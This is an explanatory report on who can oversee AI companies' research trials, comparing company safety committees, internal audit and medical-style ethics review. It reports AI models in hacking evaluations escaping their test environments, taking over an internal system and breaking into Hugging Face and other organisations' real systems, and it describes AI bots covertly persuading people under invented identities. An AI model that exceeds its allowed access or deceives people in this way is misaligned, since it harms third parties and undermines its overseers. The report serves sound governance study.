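# Who Can Check an AI Company's Research Trials: Internal Oversight, Outside Access and Monitoring of Facilities

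## What counts as an AI research trial, and who could check one

An AI research trial is any training run, evaluation, experiment or internal use of an AI system that a company carries out to learn something, before or apart from releasing the system to the public. Companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run trials constantly and use the results to decide what to release and what to build next. Most trials harm nobody. Some damage a stranger's computers or manipulate people who never agreed to take part, and these trials mostly happen on premises and machines that only the company can see. The company's own governance, meaning its managers, committees and board, largely determines whether anyone objects in time. An outsider's ability to check the objection depends on what they may see, measure or demand.

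The sponsor of a trial is the company that starts it, pays for it and controls it. An outside party is anyone not under the sponsor's direction, such as an evaluator, a regulator, a journalist, a competitor or a member of the public. A contractor that the sponsor hires to build a test is under the sponsor's direction for that trial, but the same firm would be an outside party if it assessed the company independently.

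### Kinds of trial

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model examples, measure how wrong its predictions are and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months. Developers cannot be sure beforehand what the finished model will be able to do, so even a routine training run is partly an experiment.

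In a reinforcement-learning run, a model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program. A scoring program, another model or a person grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model therefore acts during training. If it works as an agent, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, its mistakes can affect the outside world before training is finished.

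An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one common kind, which measures hacking skill. Testers give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that secret information is stored on another machine in the network, and leave it to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses for its public models because it wanted to measure the underlying model. It says this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

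Internal deployment means a company's own use of an AI model that it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words and adds that the system must already be in use rather than still in development. Staff may use such a model to write code, analyse experiments or launch further training runs, often with fewer restrictions than customers would face.

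An engineer who uses an unreleased model to tidy up a spreadsheet is doing office work, not research. That use becomes part of a trial only when the company collects the results to find out how the model behaves. In practice, the two overlap. Kwon and Casper find that some of the AI laws they study exempt research without saying clearly where it ends and everyday operation begins.

### Where trials happen, and who sees them

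A trial usually runs in one place while people read its results in another. Large training and reinforcement-learning runs need data centres with thousands of accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do most AI computation. Some of these data centres belong to the AI company. Technicians there see racks, cables and failing parts, but only staff with the right permissions, who may work in another country, can see what the accelerators are computing. If the company rents cloud capacity instead, the provider owns the machines and knows how many the customer uses, for how long, and with how much electricity and network traffic. The provider does not ordinarily read the customer's data, so it can host a trial for months without knowing it.

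Evaluations and internal deployment draw on the same data centres, but the people involved are mostly at their desks, and sometimes the office itself is the test site. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a one-week market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees in San Francisco. The agents dealt with one another over Slack, and according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* no human intervened once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at once, one real and three only for study, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person's agent a stronger or a weaker model. The employees were volunteers with $100 each to spend, so little was at stake, but those with weaker agents got worse deals and did not notice, even though the trial took place in their own workplace.

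Using a contractor's test environment further divides what each party can see. Anthropic hires outside firms to build and help run some of its hacking tests. One of them, Irregular, supplied an environment that Anthropic understood to be sealed off from the internet. The environment had internet access, but neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026.

Outside parties see far less. Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Kwon and Casper argue that a system used only internally produces no such signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. This is slightly too strong, since a trial that goes wrong can leave traces on other people's machines. But somebody has to find and recognise those traces, and Anthropic's case suggests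 that this cannot be relied on.

### Four kinds of ethical concern

Harm to third parties is the most familiar concern. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but when Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, the two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

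Experiments on people without their consent are different because they are wrong even if they go as planned. The Decoder reported that University of Zurich researchers had AI bots write 1,783 comments over four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The bots posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among other invented characters, according to the forum moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. A university team ran this experiment, but a company with a popular chatbot would find it easier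 to run because it already has users.

A trial can also create a dangerous capability that remains after the trial ends. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of hacking tasks to find out how good it can become. The company then has a powerful hacking tool, whether or not it ever sells access, and a thief or malicious employee could use it against others. Kwon and Casper describe a milder and more routine case, in which companies often keep "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request, for internal research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk.

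Whether a trial can harm the AI system itself is contested. Suppose testers repeatedly tell a model that they are about to delete it, to see what it does. They may be mistreating the model if it has experiences of some kind, but not if it has none. Some philosophers and AI researchers take this possibility seriously enough to want precautions, while others think it confuses text about distress with distress. There is no agreed test to settle the matter. Unlike with the other concerns, a person with full access to the logs and the building could establish exactly what the testers did and still not know whether they had harmed the model.

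### Noticing, voicing, verifying and stopping

Stopping a bad trial involves four steps that are easy to confuse. Someone has to notice the problem and report it to a person who can act on it. That person, or another, then has to verify the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Finally, someone needs the power to stop the trial.

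In the Zurich experiment, knowledge of the trial and the power to stop it lay with different bodies. The university's ethics committee knew of the plan, told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. But its decisions were not legally binding, according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit had the power to ban the accounts, but did so only afterwards, because neither the company nor the forum's moderators had known about the experiment while it ran.

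The problem with Anthropic's hacking tests was different: outside verification was slow. The company began a review on 23 July 2026, found suspicious transcripts and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. When it published its account a week later, it was still discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. Until such a review takes place, outsiders must rely mainly on the company's word for how many incidents there were and how its models behaved.

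Verification is hard partly because the company running the trial controls the evidence. Brundage and colleagues list what an auditor might want to see: records of how the company allocated its computing power, messages in which staff escalated concerns, board minutes, interviews with employees, and a walkthrough of a process from start to finish. Even an auditor who has seen much of this faces what they call the completeness problem, which is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system and training run. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who need information to oversee a company but can compel the company to provide it only through oversight.

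An outside party can try to find out the facts in four ways. The company can admit an evaluator by agreement, as Anthropic did when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking its internal monitoring systems to find their weak points. A public authority may have a legal right to inspect without the company's agreement, although *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as an open question how far the European Union's main AI law applies to systems used only internally. Someone with the right instruments could measure the facility's power draw or heat, or observe it from orbit, and infer something about the computation inside. Someone could also photograph, record or intercept what goes on there without the company's consent, which the law often forbids.

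### An invented trial

An invented case can test these distinctions, and it can be similar to experiments that researchers have already run. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a set of data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. The analysts chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) discusses the result as a problem for human oversight of work done with AI.

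Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much weaker effect. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave one group a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The two studies are compatible because the analysts were choosing between options that the evidence left open, while the chatbot was arguing against opinions people already held. But a sponsor planning its own covert trial could not tell from these studies how much influence its agents would have.

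Suppose a company has an unreleased model and wants to know how well agents built on it can change people's minds. It connects the agents to its chat service for 20,000 users, who have accepted the general terms of service but don't know they are in a study. Whenever a conversation turns to money, the agents argue for a position the experimenters have assigned, such as leaving an employer's pension scheme. The agents run on rented cloud capacity, and a contractor scores the transcripts for shifts of opinion. A researcher on the team reads a sample of the transcripts and finds that one man, after his ninth conversation, wrote that he had left his scheme. She tells her manager that the trial should stop.

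She noticed the problem because she happened to read that transcript. The man has not noticed it and thinks he received advice. The contractor has seen many users' opinions shift but may not know that the users are unaware of the trial, and the cloud provider has seen a customer using a lot of computing power. Did anyone at the company have the job of looking for such a problem before the trial began?

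She has also objected, but only to a manager who wants the results by the end of the month. Can she go past him to a safety committee or the board, and would either have to answer her? If she goes to a regulator or a journalist instead, how much may she tell them, and what happens to her job?

Suppose a journalist does hear about the trial, and the company replies that it was a routine product test the users had agreed to. The agents' instructions would show whether they were told to argue for one side, and the consent records would show what the users knew, but both are on the sponsor's systems. Would an invited evaluator be allowed to see them, and could an inspector demand them? Does a data centre draw power differently when its agents persuade people than when they only help them? How would anyone find out whether this was the only trial of its kind?

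The manager or the chief executive could end the trial this afternoon. The cloud provider could cut off the machines, and a court or a regulator might be able to order a halt. Which of them knows enough to act while the remaining users are still talking to the agents, and which has a reason to?

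## Ethical review before a trial starts: medicine and AI companies compared

If the company in the pension trial had been testing a new drug instead of persuasive agents, an ethics committee would have had to approve its plan before it started, participants would have had to consent, and the company would have had to report serious harm to the government. In the United States, an AI company that experiments on its users with its own money usually doesn't have to meet any of these requirements.

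### What a drug company must accept

By law, American drug trials must follow the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), describes in more detail how sponsors and doctors should run a trial. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, published it in January 2025. The European Medicines Agency adopted it with effect from 23 July that year (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*), and the FDA announced its own final version in September (FDA, 2025). FDA guidance is not legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*), but a sponsor that ignored it would still have to obey the regulations.

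Before the first patient takes the drug, the sponsor sends its plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, must also approve the trial. The board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It checks whether the design keeps the risks as low as possible and whether the expected benefits and knowledge justify those risks. It can demand changes or refuse approval. Once the trial is running, the board reviews it at least once a year and can withdraw approval if patients suffer unexpected serious harm. Many sponsors pay commercial boards for these reviews, so a board outside the company can still depend on the company's fees.

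The doctors running the trial must then obtain informed consent from each participant. They tell the patient that the treatment is experimental, what will happen, which risks they foresee, what other treatments exist, and that the patient may leave at any time without penalty. Clicking to accept general terms of service would not meet this standard because the terms do not describe a particular trial. The FDA allows a few exceptions, mainly for emergencies in which the patient cannot consent and for studies with minimal risk.

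In many large trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug, so the doctors may not notice that it is harming patients. A data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians from outside the company, can detect the harm by comparing patients who get the drug with those who don't while the trial is running. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. FDA regulations require such a committee only for emergency research without consent. For other trials, the sponsor largely decides whether to have one, although regulators expect one when patients could die or suffer serious injury.

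Doctors must also report each serious adverse event, such as a death, a hospital admission or a lasting disability, to the sponsor immediately. If the event was unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and the trial's other investigators. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 7 days. In the pension trial, the researcher told her manager about the man who had left his scheme, but the manager did not have to tell anyone else.

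The FDA can also check what sponsors tell it. Its inspectors visit sponsors, hospitals and review boards, copy records, and compare patients' medical files with the data the sponsor submitted. The agency can halt a trial, disregard its results or bar a doctor from testing drugs. It inspects only a small share of trial sites, but a sponsor needs its approval to sell the drug, so a company that submits false records may be unable to sell the drug at all. No US agency has a comparable power over the release of an AI model.

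### When the Common Rule binds a private company

Outside medicine, the main US protection for research participants is the Common Rule, a policy that many federal agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services' version, 45 CFR 46, generally requires IRB review and informed consent. The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has taken steps to apply the policy (Social Security Administration, *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*).

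A private company therefore comes under the Common Rule if it uses a federal grant or contract to study people, even if the money reaches it through a university. It can also agree to follow the rule, for instance in a contract with a university partner. State law can require more than the federal rule does. Maryland, for example, requires anyone who does research on human subjects there to follow the federal rules, whoever pays. Otherwise, the Common Rule does not bind a company that uses its own money for a study no federal agency regulates. A grant for one project does not extend the rule to the company's other projects.

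Drug companies cannot avoid review by paying for their own trials, because the FDA's separate regulations apply regardless of funding. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), which revised the Common Rule, still does not extend it to clinical trials without federal funding.

Even with federal funding, only some AI trials would fall under the rule. According to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, the rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge, and a human subject as a person from whom a researcher obtains data by intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A study of how chatbots persuade people meets both definitions, though a company might argue that it wasn't research because the company only wanted to improve its own product. A hacking evaluation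 normally has no human subject, even if the model gets into a stranger's database.

The Common Rule allows some secret experiments. A review board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. A board might have allowed Facebook's best-known experiment on these grounds, but no board had to review it.

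### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows users their friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who never meet. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of disappearing from the feed on a given viewing. For another, the same happened to negative posts. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

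The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in every 1,000, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points.

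These are averages over roughly 155,000 people per group, so they are weak evidence of how the trial affected a user who was already depressed. The software processed the posts without any researcher reading them. This protected privacy, but it also meant nobody on the team could notice a user in distress and report it.

The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Two of its three authors had ties to Cornell University, whose ethics board might have been expected to review the work. *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) gives the authors' explanation to the journal, which Cornell later confirmed, that the board had decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Retraction Watch reported a slightly different account from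 Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, who said the authors' letter had claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Cornell researchers merely received old data.

Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that its methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. In *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, Fiske and Hauser later observed more generally that commercial experiments online are everywhere, and that participants are protected only by user agreements they typically have not read.

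### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The researchers who put bots on r/ChangeMyView submitted their project to a faculty ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024. The project examined whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, only one of the project's four studies used bots on forums. The committee advised the team to justify that approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The team told participants nothing during the experiment and broke the forum's ban on AI comments.

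Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The team randomly assigned 1,061 posts to one of three kinds of AI reply, according to its own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's posting history. In the third, a model trained on past delta-winning comments imitated the community's style. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media reported.

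The generic replies won a delta 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the imitations 9%, compared with 3% for replies by ordinary users. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the team dropped posts that their authors later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061, and did not randomly assign the human replies used for comparison. A delta is also a public gesture, and nobody checked whether the change of opinion lasted. The difference between the personalised and generic replies was well within the margin of error, so the team profiled people without their knowledge and did not show that this made the replies more persuasive.

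According to the same summary, the university's committee approved the study and a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the 1,532 comments in the archive that the moderators released. In 657 of them (43%), the bot claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. In 65%, it appealed to experience, which a language model does not have in the sense readers would have understood. The study's researchers evidently did not count such inventions as unethical when they checked the comments.

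The committee also had no control over the project once it began. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study afterwards, so it held the researchers responsible. The forum's moderators said in a statement in the AI Incident Database that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its original plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee. In a drug trial, a sponsor would normally need the board's approval before making such a change.

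After the disclosure, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university still called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings, according to Retraction Watch. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish. The faculty committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Dominique Sprumont, president of the research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics" and also criticised the quality of the study.

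The researchers' best defence was that paid volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from people arguing on their own account. This is a real limitation, but other teams have accepted it and still learned a good deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three studies in which all participants gave informed consent. Committees at Oxford and MIT approved them, as did a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants learned beforehand that the information might be inaccurate, and those who had heard arguments for a conspiracy received a correction before they left. OpenAI also used r/ChangeMyView to test its models' persuasiveness, but the moderators, quoted by Retraction Watch, said it worked from a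 downloaded copy and did not experiment on people without their consent.

### Ethics committees at AI companies

A few AI companies have ethics committees for research on people. Google DeepMind has named a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee as the reviewer in papers on experiments with recruited participants, and Microsoft Research has had its own institutional review board (IRB). These committees review research with human participants, so they would not ordinarily review a training run or a hacking test that has none. No leading AI company is publicly known to require an ethics committee's approval for all its trials, though one could do so without outsiders knowing. Some companies also have safety committees, which mainly deal with dangerous capabilities and releases.

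DeepMind once let outsiders examine its health business, which worked with British hospitals. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) had eight members and published annual reports. It did not oversee DeepMind's AI research as a whole, and it ended after Google absorbed the health business.

### The case for treating AI trials like drug trials

Drug companies need independent approval before a trial. Anyone who wants the same rule for AI companies has to show first that the stakes are comparable. Everyone in a drug trial's treatment group takes the drug, but most AI trials affect nobody outside the company. If every training run needed approval, reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless work.

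But ethics committees do not review all research in full either. MIT's committee exempted the conspiracy studies, while a new cancer drug gets a full review. An AI company could likewise screen its trials and send for full review only those in which a model can reach real networks, learns a dangerous skill or tries to influence people without their knowledge. Some trials would clearly meet these criteria, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

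The comparison with medicine also works only when researchers can identify their subjects and ask for consent. A persuasion trial has such subjects. Facebook, for example, selected people by their user IDs. Anthropic could not have asked for consent from the three organisations that its models broke into, because it did not know that the tests would affect them. Under US rules, review boards are also supposed to exclude the long-range effects of applying a study's findings from their assessment of risk. A board that followed these rules might not consider who could later use a model before approving a training run that taught it to hack.

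Biology has a better precedent for these trials. Institutions that receive US government funding for work with genetically modified organisms have biosafety committees, which review containment and the danger to people outside the laboratory. Such a committee could have asked Anthropic and its contractor to prove that the test environment had no internet access, which both had wrongly assumed. Consent would still be the right safeguard for persuasion trials.

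A drug trial has a first patient and a last visit, but software companies experiment all the time, and a committee would find it hard to approve work that changes every week. Facebook's paper describes the emotion experiment as one test of an algorithm that the company continually develops, and internal deployment may have no planned end. Still, a company that wants to compare groups has to fix dates, and Facebook's experiment ran from 11 to 18 January. A training run also has a planned start and a budget for computing power. Open-ended work could need renewed approval each year and after any major change, as it does in medicine. Because the model still exists after a training run ends, the approval would also have to set conditions for its later use.

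The most doubtful premise is that there are enough competent reviewers. A drug board can read animal studies before a human takes the first dose, but developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. The companies employ many of the people best placed to guess. Less expert reviewers might delay harmless trials for months and approve a dangerous one with unwarranted confidence.

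Training could reduce this problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute and two partners wrote six mock research proposals for *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on ethics review of AI research, and experts at a workshop found such cases useful for training. The Zurich committee also shows that reviewers can see what is wrong with a trial without understanding the model in detail. It told the researchers to inform participants and obey the platform's rules, but had no power to make them. Their failure to do so later caused much of the outrage.

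Even an expert committee would have to approve a training run without being able to foresee its result. Doctors face similar uncertainty when they first give a drug to people, so they start with a low dose in a few volunteers and decide in advance which results will stop the trial. A committee could ask an AI company for a smaller run first, strict limits on the model's access to tools, and the name of the person who must halt the run if the model exceeds those limits.

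## Oversight inside the company: safety committees, boards and internal audit

An AI company's own managers decide whether to start, delay or stop its training runs and hacking tests, because no ethics committee has to approve them. Most large developers also have a safety committee or a responsible officer to advise or check the managers, and some have a board that can overrule them. These bodies mainly review releases, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, during tests.

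### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tests new models for a few dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. Before it releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model below Critical can go through many trials before the main check, which comes just before release.

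The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. Management appoints its members, who are senior OpenAI staff from different departments. The group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI explained when it revised the framework in 2025. Leadership also sets the deadlines, so the people who can reject the group's advice are the same people who decide the schedule.

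The Safety and Security Committee is further from management. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024, OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until their concerns were addressed. When OpenAI reorganised its business in 2025, it promised California's attorney general that safety decisions would come before financial ones. Fortune (2025) reported that, under this agreement, Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

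The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. When it announced his appointment, the OpenAI Foundation described the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which is broad enough to include trials. But the only power OpenAI has described in detail concerns releases, and the committee relies heavily on company leaders for information. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, citing confidentiality.

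The foundation's board can also appoint and dismiss the company's directors. In November 2023, an earlier OpenAI board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board with the legal right to overrule management may be unable to use it if employees and investors side with management.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to extend its reviews to trials. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that reinforcement-learning runs on the most capable models should continue only with structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument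 about the risks backed by evidence, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make its own safety cases as rigorous. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which agents act, and could stop such a job centrally within 35 seconds.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new arrangement as a safety review at each step from research to internal use to release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so a trial could go ahead without either body looking at it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the European Union's AI Act, but the company still uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

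### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making sure the company follows it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, took the post in 2024. Under the version then in force, he and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for further training or release. This gave him more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But he was hardly independent, because he was a senior manager with a large stake in Anthropic's success.

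Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company dropped this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic would now consider pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, and it publishes reports on the risks of its models.

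The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees do not approve individual trials or releases. To stop a dangerous trial, they would have to hear about it, persuade or replace directors and wait for the board to act, and the trial would probably be over by then.

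Google DeepMind relies on committees of its own senior staff, who work for the managers whose projects they review. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects and releases, and its AGI Safety Council considers extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, these councils or a similar Google body approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. In September 2025 the company extended the framework's safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

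Google has also interpreted its framework loosely. It promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026, an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, Gallagher's watchdog organisation, asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had done additional tests.

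In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that could make a catastrophe possible if the company could not reduce the risk. A group of senior managers decides whether a model may go ahead. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its board could not oppose him for long. Meta's Oversight Board is more independent, but it rules on what users may post and has no authority over AI trials.

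xAI's framework of August 2025 provided for individual "risk owners" among the staff and no independent committee. It did contain an unusually clear limit on releases: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

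METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development, and arrangements for internal and external oversight, among the features these company policies share. But the policies mostly start from what a model can do, so they leave out much of what can go wrong in a trial. The researcher's manager could truthfully tell her that the pension trial had broken no safety policy. At OpenAI, the trial might never reach the advisory group, because the company removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later, but a model that talks one man out of his pension scheme may fall far below a threshold meant for large-scale harm.

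### What an internal audit could find

Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit unit, which checks the work of other units and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a unit could work at an AI company. A chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. Auditors would then examine the areas with the greatest risks, such as model tests and safety committee decisions.

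The reporting line matters because a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the same managers whose plans it reviews. An auditor who found that managers had ignored the group could tell the directors without asking the managers first. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but lets them choose who. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone yet checks the governance of AI companies as a whole. Outside evaluators mostly test particular models and safeguards.

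The paper divides the information an auditor might want into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide. Procedural information shows how a control is supposed to work. To find out whether it does work, an auditor needs operational information, such as incident records and staff interviews, and technical information, such as logs, test results and sometimes the model's weights. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies that would have satisfied an auditor who read nothing else, but it did not fix a known flaw before hackers used it in 2017.

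The same could have happened at OpenAI in June 2026. An auditor could have read, correctly, that the company monitored its agents. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later disclosed that this monitoring focused on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. The auditor would have needed technical records to find this gap.

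The most useful evidence is also the most dangerous to share. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a detailed description of its safeguards helps an attacker get past them. An in-house audit team reduces this danger because it works on the company's secure systems, but outsiders may not trust employees to criticise their employer. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company would have to send it sensitive data, and the firm might hope to sell the company other services.

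Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is for the head of audit to be an employee and for outside specialists to help with particular audits. The company can limit what the specialists see and for how long. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two of its models. If a company refuses its auditors any technical evidence, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance, so that directors know what nobody has checked.

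Auditors are also slow. They usually return to a high-risk area once a year, while AI companies were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, according to a figure the paper cites. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Around 26 May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents accessing the internet without permission. A rapid review ordered that day would have finished between 7 and 21 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within that period, on 11 July. Software could check some controls continuously, but it would also need to be audited.

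### The Hugging Face breach

The breach began in an evaluation of hacking skill, which OpenAI, like Anthropic, ran without some of its usual safeguards. The evaluation involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

OpenAI had two more warnings after the one in May, according to its incident report. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in the hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal system, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the system offline and made security changes, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of what the agents were doing. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents escaped from the test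 environment the next day.

From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the production systems that Hugging Face's customers use. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July and had also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

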